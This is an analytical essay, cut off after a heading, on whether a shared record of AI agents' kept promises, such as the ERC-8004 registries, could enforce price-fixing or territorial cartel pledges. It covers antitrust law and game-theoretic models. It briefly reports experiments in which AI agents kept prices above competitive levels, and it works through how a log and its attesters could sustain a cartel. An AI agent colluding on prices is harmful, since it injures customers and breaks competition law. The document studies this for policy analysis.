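# Can a record of kept promises among AI agents enforce a cartel?

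## What a performance log records, and why cartels lack a court

A performance log is a shared record of whether each participant kept or broke its commitments. It holds no prices, quantities or plans. The participants here are AI agents, which are programs, mostly built on large language models, that take a general instruction from a person or a firm and then search, negotiate, buy and sell with little supervision. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, describe a shift in AI development towards agents that enter into economic relationships while carrying out long plans. Such an agent will often deal with a stranger and, before paying, have little evidence of the stranger's reliability except its history.

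People mostly leave this problem to platforms. Singh (2026) points out in *What is ERC-8004?* that marketplace reviews are stored in one company's database, and that chargebacks exist because a card network stands between buyer and seller. Agents that work across companies and countries may have no such firm in common, which is the usual argument for giving them a shared record.

Competitors may also promise each other to fix prices, limit output, rig bids, or divide customers or territories (a "cartel pledge"). Cartels have always had trouble making their members keep these pledges, partly because courts won't enforce them. A log of kept promises might provide some of the enforcement that courts refuse.

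### One delivery, followed through the log

In an invented example, a flour mill's selling agent promises a bakery's buying agent forty sacks by noon on Friday. Both agents sign the promise and enter it in the log. It is then a commitment, which means a promise whose later performance the log records. The entry can hold a hash instead of the terms themselves. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from the text. Anyone who has the text can check it against the hash, but the hash alone does not reveal the text.

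On Friday somebody, called the attester, has to report what happened. The attester could be the bakery's agent, a haulier with no stake in the deal or an automatic check such as a scanner on the loading dock. If the flour came on time, the log shows the commitment as kept. If it didn't, the mill's agent gets a breach mark, which is an entry recording a broken commitment.

The following week, a restaurant's agent that has never bought from the mill looks up the record and finds 212 commitments kept and three broken, so it might pay in advance. The mill's agent can foresee this on Thursday night, when a second buyer offers more for the same flour. If it sold to that buyer, the mill would lose the bakery's goodwill and some business with everyone who later reads the log.

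A performance log is content-blind if its readers can see whether an agent kept or broke a promise, but not what it promised. Businesses have ordinary reasons to want such a log. A flour mill, for example, would not want its rivals to read its order book. The drawback is that a restaurant's agent could see that the mill's agent kept 212 promises, but could not tell whether all of them were to deliver flour or one was to a rival mill to keep the price up.

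Only the log's operator, the person, firm or group that sets its rules and can change or refuse entries, might be able to keep that odd promise out. Some logs may not have an operator. People build blockchains, which are databases copied across many computers so that no single party can rewrite them, largely to avoid having one.

### The nearest real example: ERC-8004

ERC-8004 is a standard for recording trust information about AI agents on the Ethereum blockchain. De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis proposed it in *ERC-8004* (August 2025). It was still a draft in September 2026, according to Singh, and had already been redesigned once. The standard defines three registries, which are programs on the blockchain that hold records and accept new ones under fixed rules.

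The identity registry gives every agent a numbered token, which points to a registration file that describes the agent and lists the addresses where other agents can reach it. The token is the same type as a collectible NFT, so its owner can sell it, and Singh warns that the agent's reputation passes to the buyer. An agent's current owner may therefore not have earned its clean history.

Feedback goes into the reputation registry. According to *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026), each entry contains the agent, the address of the client rating it, a number that can be negative and have decimals, and two free-form tags for what the number measures. The client can also include a link to a longer file, which can name the task and contain proof of payment, and a hash of that file. The registry broadcasts the link and the hash when the client submits the feedback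 but does not keep them in its own storage. Withdrawing feedback only flags it as withdrawn, so the original stays readable. Anyone can attach a reply to feedback.

Almost anyone may write an entry. Reviewers do not have to register, and the only firm restriction is that an agent's owner, and anyone the owner has authorised to manage it, cannot rate that agent. An earlier version of the text, published on Ethereum's standards site, required the agent to sign an authorisation before a client could rate it, but the deployed version has dropped that step.

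The validation registry comes closest to the attester in the flour example. An agent asks a named validator to check a particular piece of work, and the validator returns a score from 0 to 100 and can attach evidence. The validator might rerun the job and compare results, or rely on hardware that can prove which code ran. But this registry is not in service. Quicknode's *Contract addresses + ABIs* (2026) listed it in April as running only on test networks, and Singh reported in September that its developers had withdrawn it for rework. The other two registries have run on Ethereum's main network since January 2026 and are now on more than twenty networks.

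The standard does not handle payment, and it leaves rewards and penalties for validators to whoever runs the validation. It can tie a registration file to an agent but cannot guarantee that the agent does what the file advertises. It also does not compute an official score, so each reader has to decide whose feedback to count. In Chain.Love's *ERC-8004*, a copy of the contracts adapted for the Filecoin blockchain, the function that summarises feedback runs only if the reader names the reviewers to include. The same copy lists an owner, and its registries are upgradeable, so somebody can apparently still change the rules. Blockchain logs with no operator may be rarer than one would think.

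ERC-8004 records feedback in general, not just kept commitments. The number in an entry can be a quality score or a response time (Quicknode, 2026). In *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum* (Liu, 2026), common tags among the 980 feedback entries for the first 10,000 agents included liveness, trust, quality, helpfulness and reachability. A few of these might overlap with keeping one's word, but none of them means that, and the feedback entry has no field where two agents can record a promise before carrying it out.

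It has no field for the lawfulness of the dealings either. The tags are free text and the longer file is optional, so on the published rules two competitors could presumably reward each other with a score of 100 for holding a price, and a reader would see two satisfied clients. (Whether readers should believe any of these scores is a separate matter, and Xiong and colleagues doubt it.)

A newer draft fits the pattern of commitment, attester and outcome better. *ERC-8183* (Crapis, Lim and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard for paid jobs in which the client locks up the money and the provider submits the work. Only an evaluator can then mark the job complete, which triggers payment. If the job expires, the client gets a refund. The evaluator may attach a hash of its reasons, and the outcome can feed into a reputation system such as ERC-8004. A price-fixing promise would be awkward to write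 as a paid job, but it is easy to imagine an evaluator that checks only whether a mill's posted price stayed at ten dollars.

### Why members of a cartel cheat

A cartel is a group of competitors who agree not to compete. The antitrust scholar Hovenkamp writes that a cartel that works well charges the same price and restricts output to the same level as a single monopolist would. He adds that members can profit without calculating that price very accurately, and that many cartels consist of small businesses with only a rough sense of how much they can add to their prices. Picking a price is therefore easier than getting every member to stick to it.

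Suppose, for example, that two mills each spend $6 to produce a sack of flour. Buyers want 100 sacks a day at any price up to $10. They buy from the cheaper mill and split evenly when the prices match. The mills agree to charge $10, so each sells 50 sacks at a margin of $4 and earns $200 a day. If one mill secretly drops its price to $9, it sells all 100 sacks at a margin of $3 and earns $300 a day, while the mill that kept its word earns nothing.

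| Daily profit (first mill, second mill) | Second mill charges $10 | Second mill charges $9 |
|---|---|---|
| First mill charges $10 | $200, $200 | $0, $300 |
| First mill charges $9 | $300, $0 | $150, $150 |

If the second mill charges $10, the first earns $300 by charging $9 but only $200 by charging $10. If the second mill charges $9, the first earns $150 by charging $9 and nothing by charging $10. The first mill therefore does better at $9 in either case. The second mill faces the same figures, so both cheat, and each earns $150 instead of the $200 they had agreed on. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The price then keeps falling, because a mill can earn $200 by cutting from $9 to $8, and with small enough price cuts the mills end up close to their $6 cost.

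That calculation covers only a single day. Mills that expect to meet again must also consider that cheating today may bring retaliation later. But the temptation is there every day, and a member can often cheat secretly by giving one large customer a private discount.

Lawful businesses often face similar temptations. The mill that had promised forty sacks to the bakery could have sold them to a higher bidder. Apart from reputation, the threat of a lawsuit from the bakery usually deters the mill.

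### Promises that no court will enforce

A mill cannot sue its rival for breaking a cartel pledge. In the European Union, Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU) governs such pledges. Its first paragraph prohibits agreements between firms that have the object or effect of restricting competition and that may affect trade between member states. Its examples include price fixing, limits on production and market sharing. The second paragraph makes the prohibited agreements automatically void. The third paragraph exempts agreements that improve production or distribution, or promote technical progress, and give consumers a fair share of the benefit, provided they restrict competition no more than necessary and leave real competition in place. A bare agreement to charge $10 for flour has almost no chance of meeting those conditions.

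"Void" means that the promise has no legal force between the parties. The mill that held its price at $10 has no claim to the profit it lost, and no court will order the other mill to return to the agreed price. If one clause of an otherwise lawful contract is unlawful, only that clause is void, and the rest can survive if it makes sense without it.

In the United States, Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade. Hovenkamp notes that all three terms require an agreement between two or more independent actors. The Act has no clause like Article 101(2), but American courts will not order anyone to perform an agreement to restrain trade, or award damages for breaking one. A cartel member who sued to enforce such an agreement would also be confessing in a public filing to what can be a crime.

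Only some agreements that limit competition get this treatment automatically. The standard example is a price-fixing agreement between rivals, which a US court will treat as illegal "per se", without requiring proof that prices rose or considering whether the agreed price was reasonable. The EU counterpart is a restriction "by object", although the exemption in the third paragraph is still available in principle. Courts judge other agreements by their effects, an inquiry American lawyers call the rule of reason. For example, a mill's promise to a bakery that it will supply no other bakery in town could be harmless if there are ten mills nearby and serious if there is one, so a court has to look at the market before it can decide.

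Courts usually judge exchanges of information between competitors by their effects and circumstances. Hovenkamp cites *American Column & Lumber* (1921), where the Supreme Court found such an exchange unlawful, and *Maple Flooring* (1925), where it found one lawful. He also describes a software firm that collects costs, prices and sales volumes from competing sellers and sends back aggregated figures. This is an information exchange, but if the firm also asks each seller to commit to charging the price it recommends, the arrangement becomes a price-fixing conspiracy, even if the sellers never speak to each other.

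Courts sometimes disagree about where that line falls. In the litigation over RealPage, whose software recommended rents to large landlords, one court described the landlords as agreeing to set prices using their competitors' pooled data. In *Gibson v. Cendyn*, a federal appeals court found no unlawful agreement among hotels that used pricing software. The hotels were free to ignore the software's recommendations, though they followed them most of the time. Hovenkamp thinks the appeals court was wrong.

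On either view the commitment matters a great deal, and a performance log records commitments. Hovenkamp does not discuss such logs, but it seems to follow that a log containing a cartel pledge would record the element that turns an exchange of data into price fixing.

### What should the log do with a cartel pledge?

Suppose the two mills enter their $10 pledge in a content-blind log, and one of them then sells at $9. The log marks a breach on that mill's record. Bakeries, hauliers and lenders see the mark but cannot tell that the mill broke a promise to overcharge them, so they trust it a little less, and it loses business for having competed. If the mill cares enough about that loss, it will keep to $10, and the log will have enforced a price agreement that no court would enforce. The dispute is over whether a log should therefore treat some promises differently from others.

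One answer is to record everything, on the grounds that an operator is badly placed to judge what is lawful and that courts and competition authorities can deal with the cartel directly. Another is to stop the log from backing cartel pledges. Screening at entry would do this by refusing commitments judged unlawful. A not-counting rule would do it later, by ensuring that keeping or breaking an unlawful commitment did not change any agent's record. A third answer is that the log matters little and regulators should concentrate on how agents behave in the market. Supporters can cite experiments, surveyed by Hadfield and Koh, in which independent AI agents held prices above the competitive level in repeated pricing games. If agents can do that without promising each other anything, keeping unlawful promises out of the log will not stop them.

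## How a record of kept promises can hold a cartel together

A performance log can enforce a cartel pledge only if five conditions hold. Strangers must be willing to punish an agent for breaking a promise to somebody else, and a bare list of kept and broken commitments must give them enough information to do it. The punishment must outweigh the profit from cheating. Customers must take part in it even though the cheating lowered their prices, and somebody must report the breach. No single work seems to make this whole argument for AI agents, but economists have studied most of its parts. The weakest part is probably the assumption that somebody will report the breach.

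### Strangers who punish a cheat

Two firms that trade every week can keep each other honest because each can stop dealing with the other. A bakery that buys from a mill only once can't make that threat, so the mill has a reason to treat it well only if other buyers would punish the mill for cheating. Economists call this punishment by other buyers community enforcement.

*Social Norms and Community Enforcement* (Kandori, 1992) extends the folk theorem, a standard result in game theory, to people who keep changing partners. The theorem says, roughly, that patient players who meet repeatedly can sustain any outcome that each prefers to the punishment for abandoning it. Kandori first gives an example of a community that keeps cooperating even though each member knows only its own experience. He then supposes that every agent carries a label, such as a reputation, a membership or a licence,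 and that a systematic rule revises the labels. With these labels, the community can reach any mutually beneficial outcome.

A count of kept and broken commitments is a label of this sort. It also addresses an old weakness of informal punishment, which is that news of a violation may not spread far enough. *Creating and Enforcing Norms*, which examines sanctions outside the law, warns that if many people must learn of a violation before the punishment works, there may be no punishment. Gossip among bakers spreads slowly and doesn't reach everyone, but any buyer's agent can check a log before it places an order.

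"Mutually beneficial" means beneficial to the players in the game. Two mills that stay out of each other's territory meet this definition, since the bakeries that pay more for flour are not players. In *Social norms, cooperation and inequality*, Dal Bó (2007) reaches a similar result for patient agents who meet in random pairs: a self-enforcing norm can support any mutually beneficial outcome, even if the agents have only simple local information. Both theorems apply equally to a promise to deliver flour and a promise to fix its price. But they show only what a community can sustain, which includes a cartel and many outcomes without one.

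### How much a bare record can support

In *Record-Keeping and Cooperation in Large Societies*, Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky (2021) ask how detailed a record has to be to support cooperation. In their model, members of a very large population meet in random pairs, play one round, then separate. Each sees only the other's record. A "first-order" record depends only on what its owner did, as on eBay. A "second-order" record also depends on what the owner's partners did to the owner.

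This difference matters because punishing a cheat often looks like cheating. If a mill cuts its price to punish a rival that had already cut its own, a first-order record shows only the mill's cut, while a second-order record also shows the rival's earlier one.

Clark and colleagues find that second-order records let players sustain almost any outcome that is better for each of them than the worst their partners could force on them, as long as players expect long lives and the records contain few errors. Everyone starts in good standing. Players in good standing cooperate with each other and punish everyone else, and an offender returns to good standing after enough rounds of punishment.

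First-order records support less. For the prisoner's dilemma, Clark and colleagues set the payoff from mutual cooperation at 1 and from mutual cheating at 0. They write g for the extra gain from cheating a cooperator and l for the loss from cooperating with a cheat. If g is at least as large as l, the only equilibrium they allow is one where everybody always cheats. If l is larger, cooperation can survive when g is below 1 or when l is above g + g². Otherwise, even slight errors in the records leave nothing but cheating. (They consider only equilibria in which each player strictly prefers its own move and no pair could both do better by switching together.)

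For the flour mills from the previous section, which choose between $10 and $9, g is 2 and l is 3 if their $200 from mutual cooperation counts as 1 and their $150 from mutual cheating counts as 0. Although l is larger than g, g is not below 1, and l is well below g + g², which is 6. Mills like these could not hold the price at $10 if they met at random and relied on slightly faulty first-order records.

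Real cartel members are a fixed group and can retaliate against each other without any log, so that result is less of a problem for the idea that a log could enforce a cartel than it seems. More importantly, customers punish a seller by going elsewhere, not by cheating it back. Clark and colleagues show that an option to walk away fixes the problem with first-order records, provided that walking away is worse for a player than cooperating. Nobody gains by leaving a partner who would have cooperated, so the record does not have to separate justified departures from unjustified ones. They also show that a community can always sustain the efficient outcome when only one side is tempted to cheat. A bakery that pays in advance and can choose another mill next time fits both cases.

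A simple log is therefore good for making sellers keep their promises to customers, but poor for making rivals keep to an agreed price. If the log ignores what each promise was about, though, a seller who broke a cartel pledge would look unreliable to customers, and any business it lost as a result would punish it on the rival's behalf.

The mills can also write some of the missing context into the pledge. A pledge such as "I will stay out of your territory for as long as you stay out of mine" allows retaliation. If one mill enters the other's territory first, the other can respond in kind without breaking its pledge and should get no breach mark, provided the attester checks both halves of the promise.

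### A pledge that fails alone and holds with a log

Suppose a northern mill and a southern mill each have a selling agent, and the two agents pledge to stay out of each other's territory. Byford and Gans (2014) study cartels of this kind in *Collusion at the Extensive Margin*. The numbers below are invented, and the unit could be a thousand dollars. If the northern agent breaks the pledge, it gains 30 once, before the southern mill can react. The southern mill then starts selling in the north, and the northern mill loses 5 in every later period.

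Whether the pledge survives depends on how much the northern agent cares about later periods. The discount factor, δ, is the weight between 0 and 1 that it gives to next period's profit relative to this period's. If δ is 0.8, a loss of 1 next period counts as 0.8 today, a loss of 1 in the period after that counts as 0.64, and so on. The series δ + δ² + δ³ + … adds up to δ/(1 − δ), which is 4 in this case, so a permanent loss of 5 a period counts as 20 today. That is less than 30, so the northern agent would break the pledge. The southern agent faces the same figures, so neither has a reason to trust the other.

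Now suppose the agents record the pledge in a performance log. If the northern agent breaks the pledge, its mill still loses 5 a period to the southern mill, but the agent also gets a breach mark. Bakeries then order less and lenders charge more, which costs the northern mill another 4 a period in lawful business. The total loss is 9 a period, worth 36 today. That is more than the 30 gained by breaking the pledge, so the agent keeps its pledge and stays in the north.

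In general, call the one-off gain G, the loss from the rival's retaliation L and the loss from the breach mark m. The pledge holds if

G ≤ (L + m) × δ/(1 − δ), which is the same as δ ≥ G/(G + L + m).

Economists often measure how easily a cartel can survive by the lowest δ that satisfies such a condition (Neubauer, 1999). A lower δ means that less patient firms can keep the cartel going.

| | Expected loss per period | Value today at δ = 0.8 | Holds against a gain of 30? | Lowest δ that sustains it |
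|---|---|---|---|---|
| No log | 5 | 20 | No | 0.857 |
| Log records half of all breaches | 7 | 28 | No | 0.811 |
| Log records every breach | 9 | 36 | Yes | 0.769 |

The middle row covers a log that misses some breaches. The southern mill will presumably notice northern flour in its own territory, so the loss of 5 is certain, but the northern mill gets a breach mark only if somebody reports the breach. If the probability of a report is p, the pledge holds when 4(5 + 4p) ≥ 30, so p must be at least 0.625. If a mark cost 10 a period instead of 4, the log would need to catch only one breach in four. The more an agent's livelihood depends on its record, the less reliable the reporting has to be to sustain the pledge, which is a problem for the log's designers because they want the record to matter.

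In this example, a log also makes a difference only when the one-off gain is between 20 and 36. Below 20, the southern mill's retaliation is enough to hold the cartel together without a log, and above 36 even perfect recording is not enough. People who think regulators should concentrate on how agents behave in the market could fairly reply that many cartels might fall outside this range, and nobody seems to have measured how wide it would be for real agents.

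An AI agent's δ isn't obvious. In discussing bargaining, Hadfield and Koh observe that people can in principle choose an AI agent's preferences flexibly. A mill's owner might tell its agent to protect the next five years of profit, which would make the agent more patient than many human sales managers. But Hadfield and Koh also cite work that questions whether language models have stable preferences. If they don't, the sums above describe what the owner stands to gain or lose better than they predict what the agent will do.

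### Why lawful business adds force and more pledges may not

A log can support a territorial pledge by making lawful business depend on it, but adding more pledges doesn't have the same effect, at least when an agent can break them all together. Ten pledges like the one above put 50 a period at risk, worth 200 today, but breaking all ten on the same day brings in 300. Both amounts are ten times those for a single pledge, so the lowest δ that sustains the pledges is still 0.857.

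*Multimarket Contact and Collusive Behavior* (Bernheim and Whinston, 1990) works out the general conditions under which firms that meet in several markets find it easier to collude. According to Neubauer's summary, contact across markets may help whenever the firms or the markets differ. If the threat of punishment in one market far exceeds the temptation to cheat, firms can use the surplus threat to deter cheating in a market where the temptation is too strong. When the markets are identical, a threat that is too weak in one is too weak in all of them, so there is no surplus to use.

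Spagnolo's *Social Relations in the Workplace* makes the same point about colleagues who are also friends. If their friendship could survive more temptation than it faces, the unused part of the threat of losing it can also support cooperation at work. Spagnolo calls this unused part "social capital".

Lawful business can supply this surplus only if the agent would lose more of it than it could gain by cheating its lawful customers. An agent that is about to receive a breach mark anyway might as well cheat those customers on the same day, perhaps by taking their prepayments and delivering nothing. Suppose the northern agent could gain 6 that way. Its total gain would then equal its total loss of 36, so the pledge would just about hold. If it could take 16 from its customers, the lawful business would add no surplus, because a loss of 4 a period is worth exactly 16. The agent would then compare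 a gain of 46 with a loss of 36 and break both the pledge and its promises to customers. A mill with a steady, low-risk trade can back a cartel pledge better than one that its customers can already barely trust.

Things change if the chances to cheat come one at a time. In *Interactions across multiple games*, Bendor, Bolte and colleagues (2025) model teams that meet a random stream of situations, at most one per period. Cooperation among team members benefits society in "good" situations, as when police officers back each other up in danger, and harms it in "bad" ones, as when officers take bribes and stay silent. In both, each member would gain in the short run by letting the others down.

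Bendor and colleagues show that the team can cooperate in every situation if the largest single temptation is no greater than the discounted value of all future cooperation, across good and bad situations. The future benefits add up, but the temptations do not, because nobody can give in to all of them in the same period. Two territorial pledges with different rivals could therefore support each other. If each pledge is worth 5 a period on average and the chances to break them never coincide, an agent that breaks one gains 30 but loses 4 × (5 + 5) = 40 in future benefits. This requires each rival to find out when the agent betrays the other, which they could do from a shared log.

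Their model also has a less comfortable implication, which is that bad cooperation can sustain good cooperation. In one numerical example, a member gains 1 by letting a teammate down in a good situation. If the team faces only good situations, future cooperation is worth 0.75, so its members let each other down. If the team spends two-thirds of its time on a task that offers chances for corruption, future cooperation is worth exactly 1, which is enough for them to cooperate in both kinds of situation. Similarly, a seller might deal honestly with bakeries partly because it would lose its cartel profits if it were marked for a breach. Keeping cartel pledges out of a log could then weaken some lawful promises too, but only for sellers whose lawful trade doesn't give them enough reason to keep their word.

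According to Bendor and colleagues, an organisation can sometimes end bad cooperation and keep the good by reshuffling its teams. Reshuffling makes people's future with their current teammates matter less. The right amount ends only the bad cooperation if cheating is more tempting in situations where cooperation is bad than in those where it is good, and if the good situations are valuable and frequent enough.

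In the flour example, if cheating lawful customers brings 6, lawful promises hold at any δ above 0.6, while the pledge needs at least 0.769 even when the two temptations never coincide. Lowering the effective δ to between those figures would break the cartel without disrupting the deliveries. But Bendor and colleagues assume that new teammates know nothing about each other's past, which is what a performance log is meant to show them. Moving an agent to new partners does little if its record moves with it. They also discuss rewarding agents for breaking ranks, which would still work. In the example, an extra 7 for the mill that abandons the pledge would raise its gain to 37 without affecting its lawful promises.

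The limit on pooling identical pledges also assumes that a firm values an extra dollar the same however much it already earns. Spagnolo drops this assumption in *Multimarket Contact, Concavity and Collusion*. Managers' pay, taxes and trouble raising money tend to make the first dollars of profit matter more to a firm than the last, so losing profit in every market at once hurts more than the sum of the separate losses. He finds that contact across markets then always helps collusion, and may sustain it in all of them when firms could not have sustained it in any one. A small mill that might go bankrupt if it lost the south and its bakeries in the same month would fear a breach mark more than the figures above suggest.

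Some of this shows up in real markets. In *Does Multimarket Contact Facilitate Tacit Collusion?*, Ciliberto found that when two US airlines had more routes in common, their prices were closer together and changed less over time. He reads this as tacit collusion, or collusion without an explicit agreement. The airlines could punish each other directly on other routes, so the study supports the idea that firms link markets but doesn't test whether strangers would do the punishing.

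### Customers who punish a mill for cutting its price

The southern mill has a reason to punish the northern one, but the bakeries do not. When the northern agent comes south and charges $9 a sack instead of $10, its customers save a dollar a sack. If the bakeries could see that it had broken its pledge, they would probably order more from the northern mill. The loss from the breach mark, 4 a period in the example, would shrink or turn into a gain, and the pledge would fail as it did without the log.

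In a content-blind log they can't read it, so they treat the mark like any other and buy elsewhere.

The bakeries have good reason to avoid sellers with breach marks. Suppose that out of every 100 marks, 95 are for missing or late deliveries and five are for broken cartel pledges. A buyer that ignored the marks would soon run into one of the 95. Avoiding all 100 sellers is therefore sensible for each buyer, even though buyers as a group lose by discouraging the five who cut their prices. The rarer cartel pledges are, the more sensible it is to treat every mark as bad news, and the more harshly each price cutter is punished. A cartel therefore gets the most from the log when few others use it the same way. If half of all marks came from broken cartel pledges, buyers would learn to disregard them, and the log would also lose much of its power to make lawful sellers keep their promises.

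In the worked example, a bakery that knew the northern mill's agent had broken its cartel pledge for money would have no reason to avoid the mill. The agent keeps each promise when keeping it is more profitable than breaking it, and leaving the cartel doesn't change which is more profitable for deliveries. If AI agents differ in some lasting disposition to keep their word, a broken cartel pledge would be weak evidence that an agent is less reliable, and the buyer would have to weigh that against a dollar off every sack.

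Schrepel (2019), in *Collusion by Blockchain and Smart Contracts*, notes that a blockchain can hide the meaning of a transaction, because the public sees that tokens changed hands but not why. He describes a "visibility effect" for the members of a cartel, who can watch each other, and an "opacity effect" for outsiders, including competition agencies, who have trouble detecting and investigating the cartel. A content-blind log would have both effects, since only the two mills know what they promised. Its opacity would shield the cartel from investigators and also get outsiders to do some of the punishing.

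Human cartels can deliberately impose a similar punishment, for example by shutting a price cutter out of the syndicates it needs for other work. The people doing the punishing know its purpose, but the bakeries would not.

### Who would report the breach?

None of this happens unless an attester reports to the log that the northern agent broke its pledge. The bakeries won't report it, since they don't know about the pledge and gained from the breach. The attester therefore has to be the southern mill, a third party or an automatic check.

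Detecting cheating is itself a problem for cartels. Cong and He (2017), in *Blockchain Disruption and Smart Contracts*, model two established sellers who can each see only whether customers come to them. A seller who gets no customers one day can't tell whether there were no buyers or the other seller undercut them, so price wars break out more often than is good for the cartel. If the sellers also keep the records of a shared blockchain, they can see total sales and detect every deviation, so at least as many collusive outcomes are possible as without the blockchain. But the blockchain also lets an honest newcomer compete by offering contracts that pay only on delivery, so buyers may end up better or worse off overall.

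Cong and He suggest that regulators could separate the blockchain's record-keepers from the sellers who use it. A performance log holds no sales figures, so it would not give the mills the information that worries Cong and He. But a breach mark could still support a cartel if the roles were separated, because it works by being visible to everyone.

An automatic check looks like the cleanest solution for the mills. Schrepel discusses the idea in *The Fundamental Unimportance of Algorithmic Collusion for Antitrust Law*. A smart contract, a program on a blockchain that runs when its conditions are met, could record a sale at the wrong price and punish the seller, and no cartel member could change the program afterwards. Schrepel thinks this would give cartels something like the binding contracts that the law denies them, though he adds that nobody has yet measured how common such agreements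 are. With a performance log, the program would only need to report the breach, because customers would then punish the seller themselves.

How well a check works depends on what it can observe. Checking a mill's public website reveals its posted price but not a private discount to one large bakery. Territorial pledges may be easier to police because flour has to be transported. A haulier could truthfully attest that a mill's trucks had crossed a river without learning why anyone wanted to know. Some cartel pledges would therefore clear the 0.625 threshold easily, while a pledge that members can break with a private phone call might fall far below it.

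The southern mill's agent is the other natural attester. It knows the terms, and it will see northern flour on its customers' shelves. Clark and colleagues suggest that people asked to report only on a partner's behaviour have no reason to lie, because the report doesn't affect their own records. That works for strangers who meet once, but not for two mills that compete for the same bakeries. A breach mark takes lawful business from the northern mill, and some of that business is likely to go to the southern one, so the southern agent has a reason to report a breach whether or not there was one.

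If the northern agent were falsely accused of breaking a lawful promise, it could publish the text of the commitment, show that it matches the hash in the log and produce a delivery receipt. If the commitment were a cartel pledge, publishing it would give the competition authorities a signed agreement to divide up the market. The agent could post a vague denial, but an agent that had broken its pledge could do the same. A bakery would see the same mark and no explanation in either case, so readers of a content-blind log could not tell a false accusation of breaking a cartel pledge from a true one.

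The southern mill also has reason to fear reporting the breach. It signed the same text, and an angry northern mill might take the document to the authorities and ask for lenient treatment. The two might prefer to settle. The breach mark would cost the northern mill 16 in today's money, so it could offer the southern agent 8 not to report it. Its total loss from cheating would then be 20 plus 8, which is less than 30, and it would cheat after all. A log deters less than the table suggests if attesters can sell their silence, if an agent can start again under a new name, or if marks can be removed or expire.

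Buyers could also choose which attesters to believe, as readers of feedback under ERC-8004 already have to. If a bakery's agent counted only reports from other buyers, it would disregard the southern mill's complaint, and the pledge would again result in a loss of 20. The mills could try to avoid this by naming as attester a haulier or an automatic checker with a good reputation among buyers. They would need one that didn't check the promise's purpose or would report on the promise anyway.

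False reports weaken the cartel even when buyers believe them. Suppose an agent that breaks the pledge gets a mark with probability p, and an agent that keeps it gets a false mark with probability q. If we consider only the current period's decision, breaking the pledge raises the expected loss from marks by 16(p − q). The pledge holds if 20 + 16(p − q) ≥ 30, so the gap between p and q has to be at least 0.625. If the southern agent falsely accuses an innocent partner one time in ten, it has to report at least 72.5% of real breaches for the pledge to hold. If it reports a breach every period regardless of what happened, the gap is zero, and the northern agent does better by going south for 30 than by keeping the pledge for 20.

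## The case for recording every promise and leaving legality to the courts

People who want a log to accept every promise can concede that it could hold some cartels together. They can argue that such cartels will be few, that the log makes far more lawful trade possible, and that anyone appointed to screen out cartel pledges would do more harm than the pledges do. Competition authorities can already punish price fixing, and a signed record might help them prove it. No published work seems to defend this position for AI agents' logs, but writers on merchants, blockchains and technical standards have made most of these arguments in their own fields.

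### Trade that courts cannot protect

New York's diamond dealers sell stones on credit. A buyer who decides not to pay can hide the stones, leave the country and sell them almost anywhere, so a court may be unable to find and seize them. The dealers instead enforce payment by refusing to trade with anyone who has defaulted. Richman (2009), in *The Antitrust of Reputation Mechanisms*, argues that these refusals could be illegal under American antitrust law, but generally shouldn't be.

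Competitors who agree not to deal with someone are running a group boycott, and the Supreme Court has repeatedly held such boycotts illegal per se. In *Fashion Originators' Guild* (1941), for example, a guild refused to sell to shops that also bought from firms copying its members' designs. The Court would not consider whether the boycott was reasonable, and added that the copying would not have justified it even if copying were unlawful in every state.

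Richman doubts that the diamond dealers could defend themselves by arguing that each dealer decides for himself whether to trade with a defaulter, even though nothing in their rules forbids it. A dealer who turns down a profitable sale because the customer once cheated someone else is acting against his own interest, unless he expects the other dealers to turn it down too. Courts sometimes infer an agreement from such behaviour. In *Interstate Circuit* (1939), a cinema chain sent eight film distributors the same letter, which named all eight, asking them to impose certain terms on the cinemas in its region. They all complied. The Court found a conspiracy without any evidence that the distributors had spoken to each other, partly because each would have risked a substantial loss by complying alone.

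Richman thinks the law should be more favorable to reputation than this, and he compares reputation with two alternatives. Ordinary contracts backed by courts leave the market open and give traders strong incentives, but they provide little security when the goods are easy to steal. A single large firm that owned the diamonds and employed the traders could watch its employees closely and hire whomever it liked, but they would have less reason to look for the best buyer than dealers who keep the profit. Reputation backed by joint punishment provides both security and strong incentives, but it shuts out people whom nobody knows. He considers it the best choice when that exclusion does less damage than a large firm's weaker incentives would. He believes this is true of diamonds, because much of the profit comes from matching each stone to the right buyer.

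He proposes that antitrust law accept "court failure" as a justification for some joint conduct, as it already accepts market failure. Courts would then stop presuming that a reputation system with coordinated punishment is illegal.

The argument carries over to AI agents fairly well. If a mill's agent sells forty sacks of flour to an agent in another country and the flour never arrives, a lawsuit would cost more than the flour. The obvious alternative to a shared log is a platform that stands between the parties, as the large firm does in Richman's comparison, but the platforms might well belong to the few companies that already make most of the agents. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic together held more than 84% of the worldwide AI agents sector in May 2026, according to an opinion from France's competition authority, the Autorité de la concurrence (*Avis n° 26-A-05 du 17 juillet 2026*, 2026).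 A log would also be less exclusive than the diamond trade, which newcomers mostly enter through family or community connections, although an agent with an empty record would still have trouble getting anyone to pay it in advance.

An agents' log might even be easier to defend in court than the dealers' arrangement. A bakery that avoids a mill with breach marks is protecting its own prepayment and would do so even if every other bakery ignored the marks, so no agreement among bakeries is needed to explain its choice. Richman notes that American courts let competitors exchange customers' credit histories when each then makes its own lending decisions.

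But Richman supports only part of the case for recording everything. He wants courts to judge each boycott by its economic purpose and effect, rather than approve or condemn them all. He warns that the power to exclude can turn a trading network into a cartel. Some medieval merchant guilds, such as the German Hansa, began by helping merchants enforce contracts and gradually became monopolies. He also finds that leaders of the diamond trade have sometimes used its system against innovators or for personal gain.

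His idea of court failure doesn't fit a cartel pledge either. A court would enforce the diamond sale if it could find the diamonds. It could easily order a mill to keep its price at $10, but it refuses because lawmakers decided that nobody should be able to enforce such a promise. Punishing a diamond thief through reputation therefore achieves what the court wanted, while punishing a price cutter that way overrides the lawmakers' decision.

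In practice, a case-by-case test also requires a judge who can find out why someone was punished. If a diamond dealer loses his membership, a judge can ask whether he stole stones or merely annoyed his rivals. A breach mark in a content-blind log shows only that somebody broke some promise. Richman's defence of reputation therefore applies much better to a log with readable promises than to one that keeps a mill's order book private.

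### The power to refuse a promise

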